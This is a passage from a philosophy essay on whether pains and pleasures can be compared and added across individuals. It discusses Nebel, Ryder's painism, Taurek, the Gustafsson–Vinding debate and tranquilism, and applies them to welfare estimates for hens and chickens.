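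One possible common unit is the smallest difference a person can notice, which Edgeworth and Ng used to measure pleasure within one life. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, argue that these noticeable differences also give meaning to comparisons between people. But some people may notice smaller differences than others. If Felix can distinguish twelve degrees of nausea and Maya only four, his worst nausea will count three times as much as hers, even if the two feel equally bad. The problem is more serious between species, because a hen might distinguish fewer degrees of pain than a human and her worst pain might be just as bad.

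### Whether well-being has a sum

Even if the father can compare Maya's gain with Felix's loss, it doesn't follow that there is a total amount of welfare in the car. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness, with gypsum at 2, topaz at 8 and diamond at 10, but these scores don't mean that a diamond's hardness is the sum of gypsum's and topaz's. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) asks whether adding up people's well-being makes any more sense.

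Jacob Nebel agrees that comparable differences let us add gains and losses. If we take the mountain road instead of the motorway, Maya gains 6 and Felix loses 4, so the net gain is 2. But summing well-being itself requires a true zero and a way of combining lives that works like addition. When we lay two rods end to end, the length of the resulting rod is the sum of their lengths. This works because rods obey certain rules. For example, if one rod is longer than another, it stays longer when we extend both by the same amount, and enough copies of even the shortest rod, laid end to end, will be longer than any other rod.

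Nebel looks for a similar way to combine well-being. One idea is to join stretches of life end to end. The sum of Maya's welfare and Felix's would then be the value of a single life with a stretch as good as hers followed by one as good as his. But this works like joining rods only if it doesn't matter whether a life gets better or worse as it goes on, and if enough barely pleasant hours make a better life than any wonderful life of ordinary length.

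We might instead try to explain the sum of different people's welfare by combining their lives into one population and measuring what grows as we add lives. If we measure the population's goodness, the sum exists only if that goodness is the total of the members' welfare. Egalitarians deny this, since they also care about how equal people are. If we measure the amount of welfare in the population, we have assumed the sum we were trying to explain.

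Another approach, proposed by the philosopher C. I. Lewis, is to choose between two groups by asking which we would prefer if we had to live all of their members' lives one after another. Because each life is lived whole, the order of events within it can matter. But according to some theories of personal identity, nobody could live two lives. A person might also think her life good without wanting to repeat it forever.

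Nebel's most complicated proposal combines facts that are good or bad for people, such as the fact that Maya is happy now. It requires that for any collection of such facts about different people, there could be an equally good or bad collection about one person, in which no fact affects the value of the others. Nebel thinks this proposal avoids many of the earlier problems, but that nobody should be confident it is true. He leaves open whether well-being has a sum.

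These problems trouble hedonists less than most people. Sidgwick held that the time at which a pleasure comes makes no difference to its value, and a classical utilitarian accepts that the goodness of a population is the total of its members' welfare. But many of their critics reject these beliefs, so utilitarians can't present the sum as neutral arithmetic that everyone must accept before the moral argument begins.

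The children's father can ignore most of this, because both roads involve the same two children and he needs only their gains and losses. He might not even need a common unit. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions about rational choice between gambles, an observer who is indifferent whenever everyone else is indifferent must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Nebel argues in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* that this theorem can support a broadly utilitarian view, as Harsanyi thought, even if nobody can compare people's well-being. The father could then treat the weight he gives Felix's nausea as a moral decision rather than an estimate of its size.

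### If pains shared a unit and pleasures did not

Minimising total pain also requires comparisons between individuals, as Ng's choice between larger cages and free range shows, so Harnad can't reject all such comparisons. But he could claim that pains share a unit across individuals and pleasures don't. We could then add up pains but not pleasures, and total pain might seem to be the only total left to minimise or maximise.

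But there are other ways to rank outcomes under this supposition. Let P be the amount of a person's pleasure on their own private scale, with a true zero, and let N be the amount of their pain in the shared unit. If everyone has at least some pleasure, we can score each outcome by

$$V = \sum_i \log_2 P_i - \sum_i N_i$$

The logarithm to base 2 tells us how many times we must double 1 to reach a number, so the logarithm of 8 is 3 and the logarithm of 2 is 1. Suppose the trip would now go like this:

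| | Mountain road | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's pleasure | 8 | 2 |
| Felix's pleasure | 2 | 2 |
| Felix's pain | 1 | 0 |
| Score V | 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |

The mountain road is better by 1. If we multiply Maya's pleasures by 4, they become 32 and 8, and the scores become 5 and 4. The mountain road is still better by 1. This happens with any rescaling, because

$$\log_2(a_i P_i) = \log_2 a_i + \log_2 P_i$$

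so multiplying someone's pleasures by a adds the same constant to the score of every outcome. An ordinary sum doesn't have this property. It favours the mountain road by 9 to 4 with the original numbers, but if we divide Maya's pleasures by 16, the motorway wins by 2.125 to 1.5.

So even if pleasures have no common unit, we can still have a rule that gives weight to everyone's pleasure and sometimes allows more pain for the sake of it. The pain-only view would favour the motorway, but the lack of a common unit doesn't require us to agree.

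The rule oddly counts doubling a barely noticeable pleasure as much as doubling an ecstatic one, and it gives no score to an outcome in which someone feels no pleasure, because zero has no logarithm. It also treats each doubling of pleasure as making up for one unit of pain. That exchange rate is a moral choice rather than a measurement, and we would have to convert it if we changed the unit of pain. Anyone who would rather not set a rate could choose the outcome with the least total pain and break ties by picking the one with the highest product of everyone's pleasures. That rule gives pain absolute priority, and its ranking also stays the same under the rescaling, but it differs from the pain-only view because pleasure still matters when total pain is equal.

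The rule works only because it keeps pleasure and pain apart. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, studied the case in which each person has a single welfare number on a private scale with a true zero. If all the numbers are positive, a continuous ranking that favours what is better for everyone must order outcomes by raising each person's number to some power and multiplying the results, which gives the same order as adding weighted logarithms. If the numbers can also be negative, the ranking must follow one person's welfare. Harnad's critics therefore couldn't use this rule if pleasure and pain were both on private scales and we had only each person's balance, but Harnad couldn't add up people's pains in that case either.

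It is also hard to see why pains would share a unit if pleasures don't. Harnad doubts comparisons because people would accept different numbers of lashes for an orgasm. If Ann would take four and Ben only one, Ann may enjoy orgasms more, or the lashes may hurt Ben more. The difference is as much a reason to doubt a common unit of pain as a common unit of pleasure.

Biological evidence, including brain scans, doesn't settle how one person's feelings compare with another's. Injuries produce similar reactions in many animals, but so do some pleasures, as the facial expressions of rats given sugar show. Pain in the broad sense also includes grief and boredom, which involve no obvious injury to measure. Čeko, Kragel and Woo found brain patterns that track several kinds of unpleasantness, but they used volunteers' ratings to find them, and each volunteer may use the rating scale differently. A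 stronger response in Felix's brain would show that he feels worse than Maya only if we already knew that equal responses mean equal feelings.

We may also find pains easier to compare because scientists have studied them more. In a report on how the intensity of feelings might differ between species, the research organisation Rethink Priorities explains that it often focuses on pain because the scientific literature does. Its author doesn't endorse any asymmetry in value between good and bad experiences.

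*The Quantification of 'Happiness'*, a thesis on utilitarianism, also shows that we can give up the common scale and still value pleasure. It argues that pleasure and pain can't be measured on the same scale, and concludes that utilitarianism has two separate parts, one concerned with pleasure and the other with suffering.

### The person in pain gets none of the pleasure

Even if we could compare everyone's feelings perfectly, Rawls would object to summing them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argues that utilitarians take the way a sensible person plans her own life and apply it to a whole society. She may put up with a root canal now because she will be glad of it later. But when the father chooses the mountain road, Felix feels sick and Maya has the fun. Felix gets no pleasure in return for his pain, so the usual reason for accepting it is missing.

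Sometimes the person in pain can be compensated. If Maya gives Felix her pudding, and he thinks it more than makes up for the nausea, both children are better off on the mountain road. Their father doesn't have to compare the two children, because Felix can weigh the pudding against his nausea himself, a comparison Harnad allows. The objection from the separateness of persons applies when the person in pain gets nothing that makes up for it.

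In the standard example, a crowd in an arena enjoys watching someone being tortured. Suppose the victim suffers 10,000 units of pain and each of 50,000 spectators gets 1 unit of pleasure. The total is 50,000 − 10,000 = 40,000, so by this measure the torture is better than leaving the arena empty. A utilitarian can reply that a football match would be better still. If each spectator enjoyed the match nine-tenths as much, the total would be 45,000 and nobody would be tortured. But with 200,000 spectators, the total is 190,000 for the torture and 180,000 for the match. A utilitarian could add that such shows make people crueller and leave everyone afraid of being the next victim. These effects are good reasons not to hold the shows, but most of us don't think the victim's claim to be left alone depends on them.

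Utilitarians also deny that they treat people as parts of one large being. A nurse with one dose of painkiller and two patients can decide which of them needs it more without imagining that they are the same patient or that relief for one will comfort the other. In the same way, utilitarians can recognise that the victim alone bears the torture and still ask which outcome is better. If we could never weigh one person's loss against another's gain, we couldn't justify holding up traffic to let an ambulance through.

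This is a good reply to the charge that utilitarians have forgotten that people are separate. But Rawls can accept that they know this and still ask what justifies the trade when the benefit goes to someone else. A root canal makes sense because the person who bears the pain also gets the benefit, so utilitarians need a different reason for trades between people.

Rachels argues that pleasures and pains matter morally whoever has them, so he has as much basic reason to promote your pleasure as his own. If so, when spectators enjoy watching someone being tortured, their enjoyment gives us some reason to let the show go on. Someone could accept this and still think that the victim's pain, or his right not to be tortured, gives us a much stronger reason to stop it.

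Ng goes further and questions whether the boundary between people matters much. He thinks that materialism makes the self insignificant, and that we have no substantive reason to care much more about our own future selves than about other people, although evolution has made us do so. On this view, weighing one person's pleasure against another's pain would be more like weighing pleasure against pain within one life. But it could also make us less comfortable with trades within a life, because if my future self is almost a stranger to me, I may have less right than I thought to make him suffer for my pleasure today.

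Gustafsson's *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation* offers utilitarians another approach, which avoids adding up different people's welfare. It starts from a known argument for saving the greater number. Suppose we can save either Ann alone or both Ben and Chloe. Saving Ben alone would be just as good as saving Ann alone, since neither matters more than the other. Saving both Ben and Chloe is better than saving Ben alone, because it is better for Chloe and worse for nobody. So saving both is also better than saving Ann alone, and we can conclude this without weighing Ben's and Chloe's combined welfare against Ann's.

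Gustafsson extends the argument to other utilitarian evaluations. The argument is easy to accept in the rescue case because everyone has the same thing at stake. In the arena, no spectator stands to lose anything comparable to what the victim loses, so we can't swap the victim for a spectator as we swapped Ann for Ben. Anyone who finds the arena intolerable therefore has reason to examine the further premises the extension needs.

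We can also side with the victim without denying that pleasure matters. One way is to follow the rule economists call leximin, which is to choose the outcome in which the worst-off person is better off. If the worst-off people are equally well off, we compare the next-worst-off, and so on. Blackorby and Bossert show that this rule needs only comparisons of who is worse off than whom. It forbids the torture however large the crowd is, as long as nobody would be as badly off without the show as the victim is with it. Leximin still counts extra pleasure for the worst-off person as an improvement.

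Maximising total utility can also lead us to treat people badly when nobody takes pleasure in hurting others. Sen considers a person who gets less enjoyment from income than others do because of a disability. To maximise total utility, we would have to give this person less money than others. Measuring enjoyment more accurately wouldn't help, since it would only make us more confident in giving them less.

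But the separateness of persons gives us no special reason to discount pleasure. Suppose the 200,000 spectators don't enjoy the torture, but each has a mild headache worth 1 unit of pain, which watching cures. The show would prevent 200,000 units of pain and cause 10,000, so minimising total pain would require holding it. Yet the victim benefits no more from the spectators' relief than from their pleasure. Anyone who objects to the original sum because people are separate should object to this one too. Ryder does, since he refuses to add up pains across individuals.

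## Can the pains of different people be added together?

If adding Maya's pleasure to Felix's pain is suspect because nobody feels the sum, so is adding Felix's pain to his grandmother's. This is awkward for anyone who agrees with Harnad that we should minimise pain. Suppose a school nurse has one dose of medicine and can either give it all to a child with a severe earache or divide it among three children with milder ones. To tell which choice leaves less pain, she seems to need to add up the children's pains, even though none of them feels the total.

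People who hold the pain-only view could add up pains, but they could then no longer reject the classical sum on the ground that nobody feels it. If they don't add pains, they have to explain what minimising pain means. One cautious definition is that an outcome contains less pain than another if somebody suffers less in it and nobody suffers more. This doesn't help the nurse, because each choice makes some child suffer more than the other choice would. Under Ryder's painism, she should help whoever suffers most.

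### Ryder's painism

Ryder, a British psychologist, coined the word "speciesism" for unjustified discrimination on the basis of species. In the 1990s he pointed out a legal double standard. Laws protecting people give each person rights, while laws protecting animals forbid only "unnecessary" suffering, which allows an experimenter to weigh a monkey's pain against the benefits to humans. Leuven and Višak (2012) explain in *Ryder's Painism and His Criticism of Utilitarianism* that he wanted a theory that would protect the individual animal, like Tom Regan's theory of animal rights, but keep Peter Singer's utilitarian focus on suffering.

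Ryder holds that pain, in the broad sense, is the only evil, and that injustice, inequality and lack of liberty are bad because they cause pain. He thinks the main aim of morality is to reduce the pain of others, especially that of the "maximum sufferer".

Ryder gives the worst sufferer priority because he thinks no one can feel another person's pain, however much they sympathise, since there is a barrier between people "through which consciousness cannot pass". He concludes that pains add up within a life but not across lives. If a hundred people each have 5 units of pain, the amount that matters on his view is 5, not 500. So neither the size of the crowd in the arena nor the number of headaches the show would cure is relevant.

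Unlike Regan, Ryder sometimes allows us to harm one individual for the sake of another. Leuven and Višak list his conditions:

- Equal interests count equally, whatever the species.
- We may not add up the welfare of different individuals.
- One individual's pleasure never justifies another's pain, although sparing someone a greater pain can justify causing someone else a lesser one.
- We may not cause anyone more suffering than the worst-off individual has.
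- We may not cause anyone unbearable suffering.

A vet may therefore draw blood from one dog with a needle if the blood will spare another dog agony, but not if it will only cure a hundred dogs of an itch that is milder than the needle prick.

Painism isn't quite a pain-only view, because Ryder gives pleasure some weight within a life. He objects to killing an animal painlessly if this would prevent more pleasure than pain. Harnad couldn't object on that ground, since a dead animal doesn't miss the pleasure it would have had.

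Ryder also leaves unclear who the maximum sufferer is. Suppose Ruth has an hour of agony from a kidney stone, and Sam has a dull backache for forty years. Ruth's pain is more intense, and Ryder says that painism focuses on intensity. But he also lets pain add up within a life, and Sam's may add up to more over forty years. Ryder has to say whether to compare people's worst moments or their whole lives.

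### Two toothaches in one room

C. S. Lewis used the idea behind painism before Ryder did, in *The Problem of Pain* (1940), to make the misery of the world seem less overwhelming. If two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity x, we can say that the room contains 2x of pain, but nobody in it is suffering 2x. Lewis concluded that there is no "sum of suffering". In his view, the most that one person can suffer is all the suffering there can be, and a million fellow sufferers add no more pain.

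In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagines having a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. His reason for helping each person is what that person stands to lose, and nobody stands to lose five lives. He thinks the same is true of pain, since many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

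Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited money, still argue about whether different people's pains can be added together, because the answer affects which charities to support. Suppose £10 would spare Hugo a very painful disease or, through a more efficient charity, spare both Tess and Leo the same disease. The second charity obviously seems to do more good. But a critic can reply that five mild headaches are worse than one severe headache only for a person who has all five. If five people have one mild headache each, nobody suffers anything worse than a mild headache. Likewise, neither Tess nor Leo would suffer more than Hugo, so tossing a coin to choose between the charities seems fairer than ignoring Hugo because he is alone.

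Ball (2025) is as blunt as Lewis. In *Where I Part Ways with Most of My Readers + My Doubts*, he calls the sum of pain and pleasure "a misleading illusion" and gives the most moral importance to the individual whose suffering is worst. He objects to multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers of beings, and would rather help a person with a cluster headache than a sardine that may not suffer at all. He says other people's suffering still matters, but doesn't explain how to weigh it.

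Leuven and Višak give the usual utilitarian reply that we can compare outcomes even though nobody feels the total pain. An earthquake that kills a thousand people is worse than one that kills one person, although nobody dies a thousand deaths. Similarly, if I have a toothache and you get one too, the situation is worse because you are worse off and I am no better off, even though neither of us feels twice the pain.

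Suppose I have a toothache, and pressing a button would give a million strangers one just as bad. We should obviously not press it. Lewis's defenders could say that pressing it would put more people in pain but create no more pain, and they are free to use the words that way. But if the amount of pain in this sense stays the same when a million more people get toothache, it can't be the only thing we should minimise.

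Ryder's position has a further weakness because he allows pains to be added within one person's life. Someone who has a headache every day for a week never feels seven headaches at once. If a total has to be felt to count, then no week contains more pain than its worst moment. Ryder can answer that one person goes through all seven headaches and may remember the earlier ones. But memory can't be what makes the week worse, since a person who forgets each headache overnight still has a worse week than someone who has only one. It may matter that one person bears all the pain, but that would be a reason to spread pain more evenly, not to ignore how many people have it.

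Even if two toothaches are worse than one, it doesn't follow that enough toothaches are worse than torture. The argument about you and me compares two equal pains, so it doesn't show whether many small pains can outweigh a large one. It also doesn't completely settle Taurek's question, because someone could agree that it is worse if Tess and Leo fall ill than if Hugo does, and still think Hugo deserves some chance of help.

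### Total pain, worst pain and worst-pain-first

We can see what depends on addition by comparing three rules. A hospital has three ways to share out painkillers among four patients, which would leave them with these amounts of pain:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Patient 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Patient 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Patient 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Total pain | 10 | 36 | 18 |
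| Worst pain | 10 | 9 | 9 |

If we minimise total pain, A is best, followed by C and then B. If we minimise only the worst pain, B and C tie for first place and A comes last. The tie is hard to accept, because two more patients suffer 9 units of pain under plan B than under plan C, and nobody suffers less.

A worst-pain-first ranking (leximin applied to pain) breaks the tie between plans B and C. The two worst-off patients have pain of 9 in both plans, but the third has 9 in plan B and 0 in plan C. So C is best, then B, then A. Ryder could adopt this ranking without changing his claims about consciousness, because it never adds one patient's pain to another's.

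Comparing the second-worst-off people as well as the worst-off would help painism with one of Leuven and Višak's cases. You can rescue either one person from a sinking boat or ten people from another, and everyone would suffer and lose equally by drowning. Leuven and Višak say painism gives you no reason to save the ten. That is true if you compare only the worst-off person in each outcome, who drowns either way. But the second-worst-off person drowns if you save the one and lives if you save the ten, so if you compare them too, you should save the ten.

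Their broken-bones case is harder to answer. You can save either one person from a broken leg or a million people from a broken arm each. If the leg causes 10 units of pain and each arm causes 9, the choice is between preventing 10 units and preventing 9 million. Both rules based on the worst-off require preventing the broken leg, even if the alternative is preventing a billion broken arms.

Ryder supports his concern for the worst-off with Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks us to choose principles as if we didn't know our position in society or, Ryder adds, our species. But if you were one of the people in the broken-bones case and didn't know which, you would almost certainly break an arm if rescuers saved the leg, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a leg if they saved the arms. Most people would surely accept the risk to the leg. Rawls wants people behind the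 veil to judge a principle by the worst position it allows, whatever their chances of ending up in it, but this seems much too cautious when the worst position is only slightly worse than the others.

The case may persuade us mainly because the injuries are similar. If each of the million people faced a hangnail instead, many of us would save the leg. One compromise is to let the number of people matter only when their pains are comparably severe, so that enough broken arms would outweigh a broken leg but no number of hangnails would. This requires some way to decide which pains are comparable.

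Ball admits that we can't know who is suffering most and that there is no obvious way to rank suffering, so painism may not be easier to apply than a sum, even though it needs no common unit of pain. This ignorance can be a bigger problem for his view than for the classical sum, because a mistake about one person's pain barely changes a total for a million people, but under his view it can give the wrong person priority.

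Ryder set out his case in *Painism versus Utilitarianism* (2009) and, after Leuven and Višak criticised it, replied in *Painism Defended* (2015). He still refuses to add pains across individuals, and he also questions whether we may trade pains against pleasures. However, he needs to do more to defend the verdict on the broken bones than repeat that nobody feels a million broken arms, because Leuven and Višak agree with that and still think we should save the million.

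### A century of bliss and a pinprick

Adding pains also has unwelcome results. In a 2022 draft, *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, Johan Gustafsson asks us to choose between two outcomes for the same people. In one, everyone has a century of pure bliss and then feels a pinprick. In the other, one person is tortured for a century while everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain.

Suppose a pinprick is 1 unit of pain and the century of torture is 1 billion. If there are 2 billion people, the pinpricks come to 2 billion units, twice as much as the torture. A negative utilitarian who adds up pains must therefore choose the torture, even though everyone except the victim loses a century of bliss to avoid a pinprick. Gustafsson points out that the blissful outcome is better by almost any other standard. Everyone would strongly prefer to live in it, it is more equal, its worst-off people are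 better off, and it contains less torture. A classical utilitarian would also choose it, because the bliss counts for far more than the pinpricks.

Magnus Vinding answers him in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. He says that the case counts only against people who think small pains can add up to something worse than torture. Ryder doesn't think so, and neither does anyone who holds that no number of mild pains is as bad as extreme suffering. (Gustafsson has another case against that second view.) Vinding also changes the case by removing the bliss, so that everyone has a neutral century followed by a mild pain. A classical utilitarian then has to choose the torture too. Vinding suggests that classical utilitarians give the right answer in the original case only because the bliss happens to count in favour of the option without torture.

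Vinding then makes a similar case against classical utilitarianism. In one outcome, everyone has a neutral century followed by a tiny pain. In the other, one person suffers a century of torture, and everyone else has fifty years of tiny pains and fifty years of equally strong tiny pleasures, followed by two more tiny pleasures. With the same numbers as before and each tiny feeling counted as 1 unit, the first outcome scores −2 billion. The second scores about −1 billion + 4 billion = 3 billion, so it is better by the classical sum despite the torture. He finds it even more repugnant to allow torture to create tiny pleasures than to prevent tiny pains.

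In another version, the main victim is tortured for a century, while everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny pleasure at the end. The alternative is a neutral century for everybody. For a classical utilitarian, the torture and the intense pleasure cancel out in each of the other lives, leaving 1 unit of pleasure per person. With more than about a billion people, these units outweigh the main victim's torture.

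Gustafsson had anticipated the first of these cases in a footnote. He replies that if the tiny pleasures are as intense as the tiny pains, the pleasures make up for the pains. Most people would then be better off in the outcome with the torture, or at least it would not be overwhelmingly in their interest to avoid that outcome. Vinding objects that Gustafsson is assuming that pleasure can outweigh pain, which negative utilitarians deny.

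Gustafsson's and Vinding's cases both count against adding welfare across people, since many small gains outweigh one person's enormous loss, as each theory measures them. But to ignore pleasure in Gustafsson's case, unlike in Vinding's, we must also believe that a century of bliss is worth nothing to the people who live through it. Vinding replies that Epicureans and many Buddhists would judge a painless neutral life better than a blissful one that ends with a pinprick. For anyone who finds that judgment incredible, Gustafsson's case remains a strong objection to ignoring pleasure, even if we blame the addition of pinpricks for the choice of torture.

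### Larger cages or free range for half

These rules also have different implications for farm reform. Ng poses a choice between slightly larger cages for all chickens and free range for half of them. This choice shows that Harnad also has to decide what minimising pain means.

Suppose a farm has 1,000 hens, each with 10 units of pain a day. A larger cage would reduce a hen's pain to 7 units, and ranging freely would reduce it to 2. Larger cages for all would leave a total of 7,000 units, while free range for half would leave 500 × 10 + 500 × 2 = 6,000. In general, free range for half leaves less total pain whenever ranging freely spares a hen more than twice as much pain as a larger cage does. But it leaves half the hens at 10 units, while larger cages leave none above 7, so someone who wants to reduce the worst pain should choose larger cages.

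Two people could agree with Harnad that only pain matters, agree on every number, and still choose different reforms. In a real flock, one hen might be dying of an infection and suffer 50 units of pain a day whichever reform the farmer chooses. The worst pain would then be the same in both outcomes, so a farmer who judges reforms by the worst pain would have to compare the next-worst-off hens.

### Counting hours in four grades of pain

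Ng wanted at least a rough estimate of how much pain each reform would prevent. The Welfare Footprint Institute produces such estimates by counting the time that animals spend in pain. Its "pain" includes hunger, fear and frustration. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Pain Intensity Categories* distinguishes four grades:

- Annoying pain is unpleasant, but the animal can ignore it most of the time and carries on with its normal routine.
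- Hurtful pain is on the animal's mind most of the time. It still eats and forages, but less well, and it stops playing.
- Disabling pain is continuously distressing, takes priority over most other behaviour and prevents most enjoyment.
- Excruciating pain, such as that of scalding, is unbearable for more than a few seconds. At this level, many people would choose to die rather than endure it.

For each harm, such as a broken bone, researchers estimate how long each stage lasts and how much of that time the animal spends in each grade of pain. They add up the time in each grade across the stages, then multiply it by the proportion of animals affected. In an example from the Welfare Footprint Institute, if a condition causes 10 hours of disabling pain and affects 70 per cent of a flock, the average is 7 hours per bird across the whole flock.

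Seven in ten birds in that flock have 10 hours of disabling pain and the rest have none, so no bird has the average of 7 hours. The Institute acknowledges that pain concerns individuals, but accepts for practical purposes that a population can have a collective welfare. Ryder rejects this step. An average is a total divided by the number of individuals, so anyone who calculates the average hen's pain has added up the pains of different hens.

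*Improving hen welfare* brings together the Institute's estimates for two reforms. One moves laying hens from battery cages to cage-free housing. The other raises chickens for meat under the European Chicken Commitment, a voluntary set of standards that includes slower-growing breeds. The figures show how much the average bird's time in pain changes:

| Grade of pain | Laying hen, cage-free | Meat chicken, European Chicken Commitment |
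|---|---|---|
| Excruciating | 36 seconds less (20%) | 25 seconds less (81%) |
| Disabling | 275 hours less (64%) | 32 hours less (65%) |
| Hurtful | 2,314 hours less (57%) | 78 hours less (23%) |
| Annoying | 4,645 hours less (69%) | 15 hours more (5%) |

We can judge both reforms without deciding how much worse one grade of pain is than another. The hen spends less time in every grade. The average meat chicken spends 15 more hours in annoying pain but 78 fewer in hurtful pain, so it is better off as long as we give a worse grade at least as much weight as a milder one.

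A later study of the same standards also found a large benefit. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute, slower-growing chickens have at least 33 fewer hours of intense pain than fast-growing ones. Foodservice Footprint's *Poultry pain can be reduced for a few pence* explains that "intense" here includes both disabling and excruciating pain. Adding their hours together treats an hour of excruciating pain, such as scalding, as no worse than an hour of disabling pain. This makes little difference when both decrease, but a great deal when we have to choose which to reduce.

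### How much worse is excruciating pain?

Suppose campaigners can either end lameness in fast-growing chickens or prevent the pain caused when slaughterhouses stun birds too weakly. The Welfare Footprint Institute estimates that lameness causes the average bird about 54 hours of disabling pain and 224 hours of hurtful pain, but no excruciating pain. Weak stunning causes the average bird about 70 seconds of excruciating pain and only a few minutes of milder pain.

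If we ignore hurtful pain, preventing weak stunning does more good only if a second of excruciating pain is at least as bad as about

$$\frac{193{,}068 \text{ seconds}}{70 \text{ seconds}} \approx 2{,}800$$

seconds of disabling pain, or roughly 46 minutes. If we count hurtful pain as much as disabling pain, the figure rises to over 14,000 seconds, or nearly four hours. The comparison with the chronic hunger of breeding hens, which farmers keep on restricted feed, requires a ratio of more than 300,000. One second of excruciating pain would then have to be as bad as three and a half days of the milder grades.

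Nobody has established the ratio. Some people may think a second of being scalded alive is worse than 46 minutes of almost anything, while others would accept several such seconds to avoid a day of disabling pain. The Institute says there is no good evidence for any particular set of weights and prefers to report the four grades separately. It suggests that prolonged suffering may deserve priority unless someone shows that brief, intense pain is orders of magnitude worse, but it would decide difficult cases one at a time.

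Refusing to add pains across individuals doesn't solve this problem, because it also arises when we compare just two birds. A bird that is still conscious when it enters the scalding tank has about 116 seconds of excruciating pain. A bird with the most severe lameness has about 442 hours of disabling pain and 385 hours of hurtful pain. If the bird with the most intense moment of pain suffers worst, the scalded bird does. But if pains add up within a life, as Ryder believes, we can't tell which bird is worse off until we know how many seconds of disabling pain are as bad as one second of scalding. Even if we ignore hurtful pain, the lame bird is worse off unless one second of scalding is as bad as at least about 13,700 seconds of disabling pain.

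The estimated hours of pain are also uncertain. For Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*, three animal welfare scientists independently repeated four of the Institute's estimates for chickens, using the same published evidence. They agreed more about the severity of brief injuries than about chronic problems such as heat stress. In most cases their ranges for the time in pain overlapped by less than half, which suggests that the scientists were too confident. The Institute's estimates tended to be lower than theirs, so there is no sign in this small test that the Institute generally exaggerates how much chickens suffer.

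Some animal advocates doubt that moving hens out of cages helps them much. PETA's *The Failure of Cage-Free Housing Systems to Reduce Overall Hen Suffering* (2026) argues that the change has brought at most minimal improvements and can create new problems, some worse than those in cages. The Welfare Footprint Institute agrees that cage-free hens still suffer, for example from fractures of the keel, a bone in the chest. But if its figures are even roughly right, a reduction of 275 hours of disabling pain per hen is more than minimal. Those figures cover only the main harms of the laying period. The Institute's forthcoming study, *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, analyses 140 kinds of experience, from hatchery to slaughter.

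These figures are for the average hen, but a reform can also change the number of hens. Martinic, Magrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *The environmental cost of welfare-driven policy changes in UK egg production* that restrictions on cages could require larger flocks to meet the demand for eggs. If each hen has 64 per cent less disabling pain, the number of hens would have to grow to almost 2.8 times its present size before total disabling pain increased. Excruciating pain falls by only 20 per cent per hen, so 25 per cent more hens would cancel that reduction. The extra hens can therefore matter to anyone who minimises total pain, but to someone who considers just the worst pain, they matter only if one of them suffers more than any hen does already.

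## Why might pain matter and pleasure not?

A hen with room to move can bathe in dust, and she seems to enjoy it. If only pain matters, her enjoyment gives us no reason to let her out of a cage, though her frustration inside it does. Campaigners for hens rarely have to decide whether this is right, because cages cause so much suffering. But anyone who agrees with Harnad needs a reason to ignore the enjoyment, and the difficulty of comparing or adding feelings isn't one.

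### Pleasure as freedom from disturbance

One possible reason is that pleasure is good only because it frees us from something bad. Epicurus described the goal of a happy life as *ataraxia*, an untroubled mind. Arthur Schopenhauer also thought that happiness is valuable chiefly for what it lacks. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) calls such theories "minimalist" because on all of them the best we can do is have less of something bad. Their supporters can still call a friendship good if they mean that it prevents loneliness.

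In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) makes this old idea precise by claiming that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for change. A craving is a conscious need to change something about the present experience, such as a smoker's need for a cigarette or a walker's need to get out of tight shoes. The stronger the craving, the worse the moment. On this view, nothing is better than contentment, so ecstasy and a comfortable doze are equally good if neither contains a craving.

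Gloor points out that something almost always bothers us slightly, perhaps an itch or a worry about work. Intense pleasure fills our attention, and for a while we stop noticing these troubles. We may then credit the pleasure with value that belongs to the relief. He also observes that we are often just as content to lose a craving as to satisfy it. Someone who longs to be at the beach may get into an enjoyable conversation with a colleague and forget about the beach, and she then no longer has a problem even though she never went.

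He adds the case of people who feel pain without being bothered by it. If their pain isn't bad for them, perhaps craving is what makes ordinary pain bad. But that conclusion would concern only pain, so it would leave open whether pleasure is good.

In Gloor's main example, you are lying half-asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning and learn that the most intense pleasure of your life is available nearby. To get it, you have to walk through the cold for a minute. The pleasure will last two hours, and you will remember none of it when you wake up. Gloor thinks you might go because you crave the pleasure or have made pleasure one of your goals, but that staying in bed is also perfectly fine.

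I agree that staying in bed is fine, but it could be fine even if the pleasure had some value, just as it is fine to leave a small lottery prize unclaimed. The cold walk and the lost memory also make the offer less attractive. If the pleasure came to them in bed, most people would surely welcome it, but a tranquilist has to say it would make their night no better.

Gloor similarly argues that although pizza may be more pleasant than potatoes, someone absorbed in eating potatoes, with no thought of pizza, lacks nothing. Only an outsider compares the two meals. But comparing Monday's migraine with Tuesday's mild headache also takes an outside view, and tranquilists accept that the migraine was worse. They can answer that the person felt a stronger need for change during the migraine, so its badness was present in the moment. A defender of pleasure can reply that the pizza's goodness was also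 present in the moment, because it tasted wonderful.

Happiness may contain its own evaluation, a wish for the experience to continue, just as suffering contains a wish for it to stop. Gloor answers this objection in two ways. First, some happy states seem to involve no such wish, since people who feel content after taking a sleeping pill rarely fight to stay awake and enjoy it. Second, even if all happy states did involve one, we would still have to decide whether creating a satisfied wish is any better than preventing a wish from arising. The sleeping pill example shows that happiness varies, but not that intense happiness is no better than calm happiness. The second answer doesn't settle the question for either side.

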